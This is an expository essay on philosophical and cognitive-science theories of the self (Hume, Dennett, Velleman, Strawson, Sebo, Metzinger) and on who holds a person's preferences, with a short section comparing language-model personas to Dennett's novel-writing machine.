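# The self as a narrative or predictive construct, and whether anyone holds the preferences

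## What it means to ask whether the self is real

In philosophy and cognitive science, the self is the supposed inner owner of a human being's experiences, choices and preferences. Whether such an owner exists is an old dispute. In *Self*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Alsmith (2025) traces it from Plato, who argued that the self exists before birth and survives the death of the body, through Descartes, who took his access to his own thinking as proof that he existed as a thinking thing, to the Buddhist and contemporary writers who regard the self as a useful fiction. Many present-day sceptics work in psychology or neuroscience and tend to hold that the mind makes the self. Their claim also matters for economics, which builds theories on people's preferences, and for the view of some moral philosophers that a life goes well when it satisfies the preferences of whoever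 is living it, because both assume that the preferences belong to someone.

Suppose Ruth, who keeps the accounts of a shipping firm, wants to leave. For years she has told everyone that she values security, and her job is very secure. She tells one friend that the firm has bad managers and will fold sooner or later, so leaving is the careful thing to do. She tells another that she is forty-one and has been careful for long enough. She is sincere both times. There is a preference here, because she has written a resignation letter and kept it, but it is less obvious who holds that preference.

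A preference-holder is whatever one attributes a set of preferences to, and Ruth's case offers several candidates. One is the organism, the animal that eats, sleeps and drives to the office. Another is the person, the publicly identifiable human being with a name, a character and a history, who signed the employment contract. A third, if there is one, is the self, in the sense of an inner owner. Ruth also has a self-model, an internal representation of herself that need not be verbal or conscious and includes, for example, her sense of where her arms are. Finally, she currently has two self-accounts, meaning two versions of what she says or thinks about who she is and why she acts as she does.

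Ordinary usage blurs "self" and "person" together. *Personal Identity and the Self* (Madden, 2024) traces the philosophical use of both words to John Locke, who applied them to a being that can reflect on its own mind. He called this being a "self" as it appears to itself and a "person" when considered in law and morality. Some philosophers, the animalists, now identify the person with the organism. Their opponents reply that a person could survive the transplant of her brain into another body, which no animal could do.

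Olson (1998), in *There is No Problem of the Self*, thought the confusion over the word "self" was so bad that philosophers should stop using it. He collected definitions that have almost nothing in common: an unchanging simple substance, the inner subject of experience, the human being herself, an indescribable private something, whatever one values most. He also pointed out that if Ruth's self is simply the subject of her experiences, then Ruth is her self, and anyone who denies that there are selves must deny that Ruth exists. Few sceptics do, so their target must be something other than the person, most plausibly the inner owner. One can deny that Ruth has an inner owner and still accept that Ruth exists.

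Some philosophers deny even that experiences need an owner. The eighteenth-century writer Georg Lichtenberg suggested that Descartes should have said "it is thinking", as one says "it is lightning". Even if this is right, it implies less about preferences than one might expect. Madden points out that the theory concerns sensory experience, and that its defenders can accept that a gymnast's ability, or a habit of showing off at dinner parties, is a disposition of a particular human being. Wanting to quit seems more like that habit than like pain, so it could belong to a human being even if pain has no owner.

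### What a unified set of preferences would be

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "agent *A* prefers *X* to *Y*". The agent may be an individual or a collective, so every preference has a holder by definition, but the definition leaves open what kind of thing the holder is. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences through choices alone, without reference to mental states, though most economists did not follow him. On his definition, an organism would only need to make choices to hold preferences.

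A unified preference-holder has a single consistent ranking of outcomes, which requires meeting two conditions. The notation *A* ≽ *B* means that the holder considers *A* at least as good as *B*.

Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, *A* ≽ *B* or *B* ≽ *A* (or both, if the holder is indifferent). Ruth's preferences over quitting, staying and going part-time are complete if she can compare each option with the others. Her preferences are incomplete if, asked whether she would rather see the pyramids destroyed or the giant panda extinct, she has no answer, not even "equally bad".

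Transitivity requires that if *A* ≽ *B* and *B* ≽ *C*, then *A* ≽ *C*. Ruth violates it if she prefers one box of Christmas ornaments to a second for its red ball, the second to a third for its green ball, and the third to the first for its blue ball, having found no other reason to choose between the boxes in each pair.

Gaps in a person's ranking differ in who or what, if anything, could fill them. Sometimes she already has a complete ranking but hasn't yet discovered it by reflecting or by watching what she does. Sometimes the gap could close in several ways and nothing yet determines which. Sometimes nothing will close it, because the considerations on either side can't be compared. If Ruth already has a preference about her job but hasn't discovered it, her remarks to her friends are reports of that preference, and at least one may be wrong. If nothing yet determines her preference,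 talking to her friends may help her form one.

Failures of transitivity are also ambiguous. Many economists treat transitivity as a requirement of rationality, and a single agent can fail to meet it. So if Ruth's preferences are inconsistent, she might be one muddled agent, or there might be no single agent there, and we cannot tell which from the inconsistency alone.

### Four claims that travel together

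Sceptics about the self often make four claims together: that there is no inner substance (an independent, fundamental thing such as a soul), that the sense of being a self is a representation, that people's accounts of themselves are inaccurate, and that no single set of preferences exists. Each claim could be true while the other three are false.

Suppose that Ruth has no soul. She might still rank all her options consistently and tell her friends accurately why she is leaving. Her sense of being a subject might be a feature of having any experience, and not represent anything. In that case, someone who denied that her self was real would be right only in denying that it is a substance.

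Now suppose she has a soul and knows of it through an inner picture that happens to be correct. Her sense of self is then a representation of something real, as a map of Leeds is. Or suppose she knows the soul directly, without a picture, and is wrong only about her motives. She blames the managers, but a colleague's promotion is what moved her. Her account of herself is then inaccurate, though she still has a soul and knows it directly.

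Plato's view illustrates the remaining case. He believed in an immaterial soul, and to make sense of mental conflict he described it as an uneasy unity of separate sources of psychological activity. If Ruth had such a soul, she could know it and accurately report that part of her wants to go and part of her wants to stay.

Because these claims are distinct, evidence for one seldom supports another. Psychologists have argued for several selves on the grounds that brain damage can destroy one kind of memory and spare another. Alsmith replies in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that such findings show, at best, that distinct mechanisms serve the various ways people think about themselves. Similarly, an experiment in which people misreport their reasons is evidence against their accounts of themselves but has no bearing on whether they have souls.

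"Unreal" is ambiguous too, and its meaning depends on whether a sceptic calls the self an illusion, a fiction, an abstraction or a construct. An illusion is an appearance that misleads, as when a straight stick looks bent in water. Someone who calls the self an illusion may have shown only that our concept of it is misleading, in which case further inquiry could still discover what selves are. A fiction is an entity that people invent to fill a role. The self would be a useful one if having a protagonist connected events that otherwise mean little. An abstraction is not made of any material, though it depends on material things, and there can be plain truths about it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett considers the self an abstraction. In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity* (1992), he compared it to an object's centre of gravity. When a critic read him as calling it a mere fiction, he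 answered in *Artifactual selves* (2016) that he had meant something like the equator, dollars, poems and software. A construct is anything that some process puts together, such as a house, so calling the self a construct doesn't imply that it is unreal. *Constructing the self*, a survey of the psychology and neuroscience, describes the self as both a product of mental processes and a participant in social life.

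An illusory self cannot hold a preference because it does not exist. A fictional character such as Sherlock Holmes has preferences only within the stories. A university, however, can prefer one candidate to another, even though people encounter only its buildings and staff. Ruth's wish to leave could therefore have a genuine holder even if that holder is an abstraction.

### What Hume found when he looked

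Hume, in *Of personal identity*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), called the identity of the mind "fictitious", and many later sceptics have started from his reasoning. He assumed that every genuine idea comes from some impression, such as a sensation or a passion. The idea of a self that lasts a whole life would need an impression that stays the same for a whole life, and there is none, because pain gives way to pleasure and grief to joy. "I never can catch myself at any time without a perception", he wrote. He found heat or cold, love or hatred, but never a separate thing that had them. He concluded that people are "nothing but a bundle or collection of different perceptions".

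Hume also explained why nearly everyone believes in a single, lasting self. Following a series of closely related things feels almost the same as thinking about one unchanging thing, so we mistake the series for the thing. We call a ship the same ship after years of repairs, and an oak the same oak when no particle of the sapling is left. Our perceptions are also closely related, because they cause one another and, thanks to memory, resemble one another. We pass along them so easily that we suppose they have a single owner. Hume compared the self to a commonwealth, which can change its members, laws and constitution and still be the same commonwealth.

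Hume's failure to find a self by introspection is modest evidence that there isn't one. It would be strong evidence if experience revealed its whole nature to whoever has it, but critics doubt that it does. Madden suggests that Hume may have been looking in the wrong place, since the owner of experiences could be a brain or an organism, which nobody finds by introspection. Another old objection is that someone must have been doing the looking. Defenders of the bundle theory can answer that the looking was just one perception in the bundle registering others.

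Hume himself limited how far the passage applies to preferences. He distinguished personal identity in thought and imagination from personal identity in our passions and "the concern we take in ourselves", and he took only the first as his subject. Ruth's wish to leave belongs with the passions. Later in the section he remarked that the passions tie a mind together over time by giving it a present concern for past and future pains and pleasures, but he did not develop the point.

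Hume looked for a self that lasts a lifetime and failed to find one. In *Philosophical conceptions of the self*, the philosopher Shaun Gallagher (2000) gave cognitive scientists a way to talk about a briefer self. He distinguished the minimal self, which is consciousness of oneself as the immediate subject of an experience, with no extension in time, from the narrative self, a more or less coherent self with a past and a future that exists in the stories we and others tell about us. Within the minimal self, he separated a sense of ownership (I am the one undergoing this) from a sense of agency (I am the one causing it). The two usually coincide, but when a doctor lifts your arm, you have the sense of ownership without the sense of agency. Something similar may happen with thoughts in schizophrenia. Gallagher cites a patient who found the thought "Kill God" in her mind and attributed it to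 "this chap, Chris".

The minimal self is a poor candidate for the holder of Ruth's preference, because a resignation concerns next year and the minimal self has no extension in time. Theorists have also complained that the notion is ill-defined, as Gallagher later acknowledged in *Minimal self-consciousness and the flying man argument*. The narrative self lasts long enough, but Ruth is telling two stories, and it is unclear whether that gives her two narrative selves or a single incoherent one.

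### Inferring what nobody observes

Statistics offers another way to think about an owner that introspection fails to find. Suppose a traveller arrives in a country without knowing when its wet season falls. Nobody can observe the season directly, only the rain. But the traveller has read that the wet season lasts a quarter of the year, and that it rains on 60% of days during it and 30% of days outside it. These expectations make up a small generative model, which predicts observations from their supposed hidden causes. The season is its latent variable, an unobserved quantity that the traveller infers because it helps predict what can be observed.

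The traveller can use the model in reverse to infer the season from the rain. Before any observation, the probability of the wet season is 25%. After one day of rain, it is 0.25 × 0.6 divided by (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.3), or 40%. After three wet days, it is about 73%, if each day's rain depends only on the season. The traveller's forecast for the next day also improves, with the chance of rain going from 37.5% to about 52%.

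Inferring the season does not make it unreal. The tilt of the Earth's axis causes it, and a traveller who has never heard of the tilt can still infer the season correctly. In *Why should any body have a self?*, the philosophers Jakob Hohwy and John Michael (2017) apply the same reasoning to a person's own conduct. Someone who likes company but keeps leaving parties early may infer that she is turning into an introvert, that she is depressed, or that the parties have got worse. They think the brain models its owner's character in this way, and that the model can be accurate. But a latent variable can also be just a convenient summary that improves forecasts without corresponding to any single cause. Evidence can bear on whether "Ruth" is like the season or like such a summary.

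Theories of the self disagree on three points that bear on whether the self is real. The first is whether the reasons Ruth gives her friends are what moved her, or whether people produce explanations that sound right and mistake them for memories of deciding. The second is whether her preference depends on her account of herself. If she settled on the story that she had been careful for long enough, or if illness or a drug took away her sense of self for an afternoon, she might still want to leave as much as before, as one would expect if the preference existed before she told any story about it. Or the wish might change with the story. The third is whether a self helps predict what she will do. Ruth's brother, her employer and a computer model with access to her records could each try to forecast her actions. They might all come to rely on the same stable variable, which they could recover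 from either her emails or her spending, and it would be natural to call that variable Ruth. Or the best forecasts might depend on how tired she is, how much money she has and which friend is in the room, without using any such variable.

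## Dennett: the self as a centre of narrative gravity

If Ruth's brother, her employer and a computer model all came to use the same variable to predict her behaviour, what sort of thing would that variable be? Dennett argued in 1992 that a self is a point an interpreter posits to make sense of how a body behaves, and that it is a mistake to look for it inside the body. He compared the self to a centre of gravity, using a chair as his first example.

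### From a chair to a character

A tipped chair falls when its centre of gravity is no longer above its base, and anyone tipping it can judge roughly when that will happen. The centre of gravity has a location but no mass or colour. Unlike a physical object, it can also jump to a new position without crossing the space between, as a water pitcher's does when you stick a lump of bubble gum on the handle. Following the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, Dennett calls it an abstractum, an abstract object defined by a theory and useful for prediction, but not a physical part of anything. Even if an engine's centre of gravity happened to follow exactly the same path as one iron atom in the crankshaft, he says, it would be a category mistake to think the centre of gravity was the atom. Yet centres of gravity do explain things. "Because its centre of gravity is so low" is a good answer to why a lamp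 doesn't tip over, and it competes with "because it's nailed to the table".

Reichenbach used the term illata for things that scientists infer without seeing them, such as atoms and neutrinos. Dennett distinguishes physical objects like these from fictional ones by asking whether every question about them has an answer. Aristotle either had a mole on his left shoulder blade or didn't, though nobody will ever know which. Readers can work out that Sherlock Holmes had two nostrils, because nothing in the stories suggests an unusual nose. But there is no fact of the matter about whether he had the mole, because Conan Doyle never says and nothing in the stories lets readers work it out. Centres of gravity are like Holmes in that they have only the properties that the theory gives them, so anyone who wonders whether they are really neutrinos has misunderstood what they are.

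Dennett treats the self as an abstraction, like Sherlock Holmes or a centre of gravity. People find it useful to interpret each body's behaviour in terms of one abstract character, and they interpret themselves the same way. These selves have approximate locations, so three people on a park bench are three selves in a row, about equally far from the fountain in front of them. Brain research may locate a self somewhat more precisely, but Dennett thinks we shouldn't expect it to trace the self to a particular cell in the hippocampus.

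An obvious objection is that fictional characters need real authors, as Ishmael needed Melville. Dennett replies with a thought experiment about a computer that writes novels. Its designers give it a stock of information and some partly random ways of starting a story, but no plot, and Dennett stipulates that it isn't conscious. When they turn it on, it prints "Call me Gilbert", followed by what reads as Gilbert's autobiography. Readers can form expectations about Gilbert as they would about Ishmael, though no self invented him.

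Dennett then gives the computer wheels and a television eye. If you hit the robot with a baseball bat, Gilbert is soon hit in the novel by somebody who looks like you. If you lock it in a closet, it calls for help, and when you let it out, it sends you a thank-you note signed "Love, Gilbert". The story now matches what happens to the robot, although the designers never added an inner Gilbert. Dennett thinks a human brain likewise creates a character without knowing that it does so. The example makes it plausible that a first-person story can be coherent, and even accurate, with no self behind it. It leaves open whether human beings work this way, and whether a machine that could do all this would be as empty as he stipulates.

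### Questions that get answers on request

Ishmael differs from a living person in that his book is finished. Dennett finds a closer comparison in Rabbit Angstrom, the subject of several novels by John Updike. If admirers of the first novel sent Updike questions about Rabbit's days as a basketball star and asked for a new novel that answered them, they would be asking him to invent the answers, not to reveal secrets or do research as a biographer might. His inventions would make Rabbit more definite than he had been.

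Dennett thinks that people constantly prompt one another to fill in details of who they are. When a friend asks Ruth why she wants to leave, her answer may settle what her reason is rather than report it. Until she answers, her reason may be as indeterminate as whether Sherlock Holmes has a mole. She can't undo what has already happened, but she can reinterpret it, which changes the character that she is.

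If Updike had forgotten the first Rabbit novel, he might have put Rabbit in two places at once. It would be a mistake to ask which version was true, and readers would probably make sense of the books by splitting Rabbit into two characters. Dennett treats what psychiatrists then called multiple personality disorder in the same way. Some therapists told him that Sybil, the subject of a famous 1973 case history, had been a single person when she first sought treatment, and that she and an eager therapist had then innocently made up her other selves. He came to think this account too sceptical. It probably explained why new characters multiplied once therapy began, but he found the evidence compelling that some patients already had two, three or four. On his view, a body has two selves if its story holds together much better around two imaginary points than around one. He calls the case histories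 only "putatively true", and his argument requires only that such a case be possible.

He also offers a guess about why people tell stories about themselves. Adapting an idea from the psychologist Julian Jaynes, he imagines ancestors who habitually asked for help aloud. One day one of them asked when nobody was there, heard his own question, and found himself answering it. Two parts of his brain that were poorly connected internally had communicated through his mouth and ears. Talking to oneself proved useful, and over time it became silent. Dennett combines this with Michael Gazzaniga's view, drawn from split-brain patients, that the normal mind is a bundle of partly independent systems. He concludes that the story a person tells about himself makes the output of these systems look more unified than it is. He admits that the evolutionary part is speculative, and the comparison with centres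 of gravity does not depend on it.

### The intentional stance

The implications of Dennett's view for preferences depend on his theory of belief and desire, which he developed most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). To take the intentional stance towards something is to treat it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants if those beliefs are true. A decent chess player, for example, can predict that a chess program will rescue its threatened queen, though hardly anyone could trace the computation. For Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour this method reliably predicts, and he holds that the method works because it picks up real patterns in behaviour.

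One takes this stance towards a whole system, so Ruth, the human being, holds the preference. Her wish to leave need not be a separate item in her brain, because Dennett regards beliefs and desires as abstracta too, as Sebo points out in *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity*. She can have the wish without anyone inside her having it first. Dennett can therefore deny that there is an inner owner and still accept that the preference has a holder.

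So Ruth's preferences are only as definite as the patterns in her behaviour. Perhaps "Ruth wants to leave" and "Ruth wants to know that she could leave" both explain the resignation letter in her drawer, and would predict everything else she does equally well. In that case there is no fact about which is correct, though she might create one by posting the letter. Anyone using the method also assumes that Ruth is more or less rational, and so credits her with fairly consistent preferences from the start. Repeated success in predicting what she does is some evidence that she has them, but if the predictions keep failing, an interpreter might do better by attributing two sets of preferences to one body.

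The comparison with physics also shows that having a centre requires very little. Two stones a mile apart have a joint centre of gravity, but it doesn't help predict what happens when someone kicks one of them. Similarly, an ingenious biographer could probably build a single character out of anybody's conduct. Dennett's claim is interesting only if treating each human being as one character gives better predictions than the alternatives.

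### Language models as novel-writing machines

Engineers have since built something close to the novel-writing machine. A large language model learns from an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next, and it can write fluent first-person prose about a character with opinions and a past. In *Role play with large language models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) propose thinking of a chatbot as playing a character, so that we can talk about what the character wants without supposing that the model wants it. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player chooses an object at the start, but a model can answer the questions without having settled on one. If the user has it produce its final answer again, it may name a different object that also fits all the earlier replies. Until the text names an object, there is no fact about which one it is, just as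 there is no fact about Holmes's mole.

Later work suggests that the character is more than something readers project onto the text. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) found patterns in models' internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, and showed that adjusting a pattern could strengthen or weaken its trait. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal patterns for many characters and found that they differed mainly in how close they came to the model's default persona, the helpful assistant. Pushing a model away from that default made it readier to claim other identities. So a representation of the character helps to produce the text, whereas Gilbert's novel merely records what happens to the robot. The analogy also fails in two other ways. Dennett wanted a process without any selves in it, but language models learn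 from human writing, including a great deal that people wrote about themselves. And Gilbert has one body and one career, but a single model can conduct thousands of conversations at once, as different characters, so there is no single life for its stories to fit.

### A narrator who acts on the story

In *Self to Self*, Velleman (2020) finds it odd that Dennett's robot describes what has happened to it but never announces what it will do next. He argues that a robot clever enough to thank its rescuers would also be clever enough to say "I'm going into the closet" and then go there, if only so that people would know where to look for it. It would keep its story and its life in agreement both by reporting what it had done and by doing what it had said it would do.

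Velleman then considers such a robot when two of its routines are about equally strong, one steering it to the supply closet for fresh batteries and the other to the library to fetch a book for a professor. The narrator, the part that composes the robot's story, says "I'm heading for the library." Because the robot tends to act in line with its story, this tips the balance and it goes to the library. If the narrator had said "closet", the robot would have gone there instead. Since either statement would have come true, the narrator is free to choose between them, and it chooses the one that makes better sense given the robot's circumstances and competing motives. Velleman regards this as deciding for reasons. On his view, the robot does have a central controller, the narrator, and an autobiography that portrays Gilbert as an agent who directs himself is true as well as invented.

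Velleman finds support for this in Dennett's treatment of multiple personality. Dennett and the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey compared the mind to a termite colony, which builds elaborate mounds without a supervisor, and explained a change of personality as a change in which subsystem feeds the brain's language systems. But patients reportedly change their walk, handwriting and projects along with their story. If the subsystems worked independently, one could control walking while another controlled speech. Velleman infers that the control of speech and the control of movement respond to each other.

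The psychological experiments Velleman cites also support this view, though not always strongly. When asked, far more people say they will vote than actually do, and those who say yes vote at an above-average rate. Velleman thinks some of them vote because they predicted it, but people who were already likely to vote are also more likely to predict that they will. In a more telling experiment, people who had been led to blame their anxiety on something other than shyness behaved less shyly in unfamiliar company, which suggests that the explanation they gave themselves affected how they acted.

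Velleman's narrator can't always make its story come true. If the robot's batteries are nearly flat, announcing a trip to the library won't get it there, and a person who says "I'm leaving" and stays put is showing weakness of will. Velleman also doesn't believe that each person has one life story. People narrate meals and phone calls in small episodes that never join up, so the narrator unifies an agent at a given moment but not across decades. Dennett could concede much of this and call the narrator one more subsystem that sometimes influences behaviour. He would have more trouble treating the story as a mere aid to interpretation, because on Velleman's account it helps cause the behaviour it describes.

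If Velleman is right, Ruth's preference could depend partly on what she tells her friends. Saying that she is leaving might be what leads her to post the letter, and either of her explanations would do. Velleman later changed his view in a way that takes this further, as Ward (2019) describes in *Moving Stories*. He came to distinguish acting in a way that makes sense given one's motives from acting in a way that makes a good story, meaning one that reaches an emotional resolution. A doctoral student may persist with a hopeless thesis because giving up would leave those years without an ending, in which case she would not prefer to finish if it weren't for the story.

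### People without a story

Not everyone seems to have such a story. Strawson (2004), in *Against Narrativity*, distinguishes Diachronic people, who feel that the self they are now was there in the distant past and will be there in the distant future, from Episodic people, who don't feel this, though they know they are the same human being as before. Strawson counts himself among the Episodic. He remembers falling out of a boat, but he has no sense that it happened to the self that is now remembering it.

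Strawson classes Dennett as believing that people are Diachronic, look for patterns in their lives, turn the patterns into stories, and revise the facts without noticing. Strawson thinks some normal people do none of this. He also suspects that storytelling hinders self-knowledge, because every deliberate recall appears to alter the memory, so people who constantly retell their lives drift further from what happened.

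Strawson's evidence is mostly his own report, together with his reading of writers such as Montaigne and Virginia Woolf. He admits that he cannot easily check his claim not to revise, since revision by definition goes unnoticed. Ward suggests that the urge for emotional resolution might guide someone's choices even if she had no sense of her life as a story, and introspection could not then settle the matter. *Spectator to One's Own Life*, a reply to Strawson, argues that an Episodic life would probably be psychologically fragmented and would certainly lack integrity. Even if the argument about integrity is sound, it would show that an Episodic life is worse, not that nobody lives one. Lukić (2024) concludes that Strawson has found a limit to the narrative view but not an alternative to it.

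Dennett could also reply that a biographer can posit a centre for Strawson's life whether or not Strawson does so himself. As Strawson notes, dogs and horses can be the subjects of excellent biographies. This reply keeps the centre of gravity but gives up Dennett's claim that we are all novelists. It also suggests that people can have preferences without making a story of their lives. Strawson says he cares viscerally about his future without feeling that his present self will be there. If so, an Episodic Ruth could want a different job next year and never fit that wish into any story.

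### Whether a fiction can answer for anything

Baker, in *Making sense of ourselves* (2016), accused Dennett of using "us" ambiguously, sometimes for real human beings and sometimes for fictional characters. When he says that we are all novelists, "we" could mean human beings, who existed before their stories, or the characters, who would somehow have to write themselves. Baker also rejected the related view that self-narratives create persons, arguing that a person must already exist for there to be a self-narrative. Avram Hiller, in *Why Narratives Can't Create Selves*, has likewise argued that narratives cannot bring selves into existence if there are no real selves to begin with.

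Dennett can answer the charge of ambiguity by distinguishing human beings, who tell the stories, from selves, which the stories are about. In his 2016 reply to Baker, he called the self an artifact of people's everyday effort to make sense of complicated activity by positing one central source of meaning, intention and understanding. On this view, the self is no more an illusion than the equator or a dollar.

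The choice of comparison matters for responsibility. Holmes cannot owe anybody money. If Ruth breaks her contract, her employer will pursue the human being who signed it, and Dennett accepts as much as anyone that this human being exists. Abstract things can also have obligations when people act on their behalf, as a company does when it borrows. So people can still be to blame if the self is abstract, provided it is more like a company than like Holmes. The 2016 comparisons therefore serve Dennett better here than the 1992 comparison with Holmes.

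### An average in place of a protagonist

Sebo objects that the character in someone's autobiography often doesn't help explain what he does. Suppose Tim sincerely thinks of himself as a loving brother, having forgotten or excused all the times he was cruel. It would be absurd to say that he punched his brother because the protagonist of his story is a loving brother. Sebo grants that a self-account can influence behaviour, as when somebody who thinks of himself as a great artist works for years and becomes one. But the cause there is the person who holds the belief, not the character it describes.

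Sebo traces the trouble to a flaw in Dennett's analogy. An object's centre of gravity depends on where its weight is, not on what anyone thinks about it. If a man believed that his head weighed a hundred pounds, his centre of gravity would not rise towards his head. But Dennett treats the self both as something that interpreters posit to explain behaviour and as something that people create by telling stories. Sebo keeps only the explanatory part. He defines the self as a centre of psychological gravity, meaning a simple, stable set of dispositions that represents the average of someone's actual, fluctuating ones. If someone spends about half their time among religious friends, where they give the existence of God a probability of 0.6, and half among atheists, where they give it 0.4, their centre gives it 0.5. People try to describe this centre when they talk about themselves, and they can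 get it wrong. When a human being has several distinct personalities, Sebo gives each its own centre, as an engineer might give each part of a loosely connected object its own centre of gravity.

This brings the theory closer to a variable that helps an observer predict Ruth, but its account of preferences is strange. Sebo describes someone who values work slightly more than family at the office and family slightly more than work at home. At the office she would take a promotion, and at home she would take a demotion with shorter hours. Her centre is a simplified self that values the two equally and would keep the present job, which she may never actually prefer. Sebo accepts this because the simplification is accurate enough for most practical purposes and decisions based on it come close to satisfying her preferences overall.

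Averaging also requires numbers. Probabilities have averages, but several rankings may not combine into a single ranking. Suppose Ruth spends equal time in three settings and her preferences differ among them. At work she would rather quit than go part-time, and rather go part-time than stay. At home she puts going part-time first, then staying, then quitting. With her friends she puts staying first, then quitting, then going part-time. In two of the three settings she prefers quitting to going part-time, in two she prefers going part-time to staying, and in two she prefers staying to quitting. Her majority preferences therefore form a circle, which violates transitivity. Ruth has a centre with a consistent ranking only if her preferences also have strengths, measured on the same scale in every setting.

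## Metzinger: the self as a model the brain does not recognise as a model

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger looks for the self inside the head, which Dennett thought was a mistake, and finds a model there but no owner. In his self-model theory of subjectivity, the brain represents the organism it belongs to, and the feeling of being someone is part of that representation's content. The theory concerns a much more basic level of experience than Ruth's two stories about her job, close to what Gallagher calls the minimal self.

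### From three features to one model

Metzinger (2008), in *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, tries to explain three features of ordinary experience. Mineness is the sense that a leg, a thought or a decision is one's own, which comes before anyone puts it into words. Selfhood is the feeling of being someone, and the same someone over time. Perspectivalness is the way experience as a whole is centred on a subject who perceives things and acts on them. When Ruth takes her resignation letter out of the drawer, the hand holding it feels like hers, she feels that she is the person who wrote the letter, and she sees it from where she is sitting.

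Illness can disrupt these features. A person with schizophrenia may experience a thought in her mind as not her own. Some brain injuries lead patients to deny that a leg is theirs. A person with mania may instead experience every event in the world as his own doing. Metzinger infers that mineness is a relation between the experience of a leg or a thought and what he calls the phenomenal self-model, not an intrinsic part of the experience.

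The phenomenal self-model is the part of the self-model that belongs to the brain's single conscious model of the world. A leg feels like mine when the brain has integrated its representation of the leg into this self-model, and the feeling of selfhood depends on having a single, coherent and stable one. Experience has a centre because the self-model is at the centre of the world-model. Metzinger thinks the self-model stays there because it alone constantly receives signals from inside the body, including those from the sense of balance, the heart and gut, and the chemical regulation of the blood.

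Metzinger compares waking up to starting a computer. He says the organism activates its conscious self-model because it needs to coordinate its senses with its movements. A four-legged robot built by Bongard and colleagues illustrates how useful a self-model can be even without consciousness. The robot makes an arbitrary movement, records what its sensors register, and generates 15 candidate models of its own body that might explain the result. It then makes the movement for which the models' predictions differ most, and uses the outcome to improve them. Once they converge, it plans its walking with the best one. When it lost part of a leg, it revised its model and learned to limp.

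### Looking through the model

Metzinger argues that a conscious self arises when a system can no longer recognise, in its own experience, that its self-model is a model. He calls this kind of ignorance transparency, because people look through a clean window without noticing the glass. Without it, having a self-model isn't enough to make a system feel like anybody. The accounts Ruth keeps are a model of her firm, but they lack transparency in this sense because everyone who reads them knows that they are accounts.

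When you look at a book, a process in your brain represents it. The process is nothing like a book, and you notice only what it represents. If you suddenly realise that you are hallucinating the book, you start to experience it as an image your own mind is producing, and the representation has become opaque. In a lucid dream, where the dreamer knows she is dreaming, the representation of a whole world is opaque.

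Metzinger offers two hypotheses about why most experience is transparent. The brain may activate these representations too quickly for the slower processes that monitor them. There may also have been no selection pressure to make representations recognisable as such, because our ancestors needed to know that a wolf was nearby, not that a representation of a wolf was active in their brains. Both hypotheses are only plausible guesses. Applied to the self-model, transparency means that Ruth seems to be in direct contact with herself. Believing the theory would not change this, because transparency does not depend on her opinions. Metzinger predicts that if someone's self-model became opaque, the feeling of selfhood would disappear.

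A transparent model of a book makes it seem that a book is there, so one might expect a transparent model of an organism to make it seem only that an organism is there. Metzinger's account of perspective helps explain why there also seems to be a subject. He thinks the brain also represents the organism as currently directed at something, and he calls this representation the phenomenal model of the intentionality relation. Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean that a mental state is about something. In *Précis* (Metzinger, 2005), a summary of his book *Being No One*, his examples include being someone who is hearing the refrigerator behind him and being someone who is deciding to get up for more juice. When this model is transparent too, the organism has a first-person point of view.

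The self-model gives a simplified picture. In it, the subject sees with his eyes and acts with his hands but has no visual cortex, and his movements seem to follow directly from his decisions. Metzinger calls this a confabulation that works well enough. He traces the ability to represent oneself as aiming at things partly to tool use. When macaques learn to pull food towards them with a rake, the map of the hand in their brains appears to stretch towards the rake's tip. He concedes that we do not know whether the monkeys feel the rake as part of themselves.

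### What Metzinger denies

Metzinger concludes from this that "no such things as selves exist in the world". He means that there is no substance that could go on existing if the body and brain disappeared, no unchanging essence at a person's core, and no individual in the metaphysician's sense of a unique and indivisible thing. He accepts that organisms exist, that some of them have conscious self-models, and that people experience being someone. But he holds that neither an organism nor a self-model, which is a complex brain state, is a self, so human beings "neither have nor are a self".

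Metzinger also declines to call the self an illusion, because an illusion needs somebody to have it. At the level his theory describes, there is only a brain regulating a body, and nothing there is sophisticated enough to be mistaken. This fits poorly with his remark, offered as a metaphor, that we constantly confuse ourselves with the content of our self-models. His argument also applies only at that level, so an adult who believes she has an indivisible soul is still mistaken if she doesn't have one.

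Metzinger argues that if a transparent model accounts for the feeling of being someone, we do not need to suppose that a substantial self exists. This argument does not rule out souls, and it is only as strong as the claim that the model accounts for the feeling. His main evidence for that claim comes from experiments on the body.

### Borrowed hands and borrowed bodies

Many people who lose an arm continue to feel it, and sometimes the phantom is paralysed. The neuroscientist Vilayanur Ramachandran treated one such patient, Philip, with an open-topped cardboard box with an upright mirror inside. Philip put his good arm and his phantom through two holes in the front, looked at the reflection of his good hand where the missing one would have been, and tried to move both together. He cried out that he could feel his elbow and wrist moving. When he closed his eyes, the phantom froze again. Metzinger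 says that the self-model moved, since there was no arm. We can't tell from one patient how often the box works, but the change when Philip closed his eyes is good evidence that vision was affecting what he felt.

People born without a limb can also feel a phantom one. Peter Brugger and colleagues studied a 44-year-old woman who was born without forearms or legs but had felt them for as long as she could remember. She rated their vividness on a seven-point scale, and her ratings were highly consistent across sessions. Magnetic stimulation of the brain area that controls movement made her feel sensations in her absent fingers. The self-model may therefore be partly innate, though she might also have acquired her phantoms by watching other people move, and Metzinger leaves the question open.

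In the rubber-hand illusion, an experimenter hides one of a volunteer's hands, places a rubber hand in view, and strokes both at the same time. Many volunteers come to feel the strokes in the rubber hand and to feel that it is theirs. When Botvinick and Cohen asked people to point to their hidden hand, their reach drifted towards the rubber one. Armel and Ramachandran later bent a rubber finger backwards into an impossible position. Only 2 of 120 volunteers reported pain, but many pulled their real hand away, widened their eyes or laughed nervously, and their skin conductance changed.

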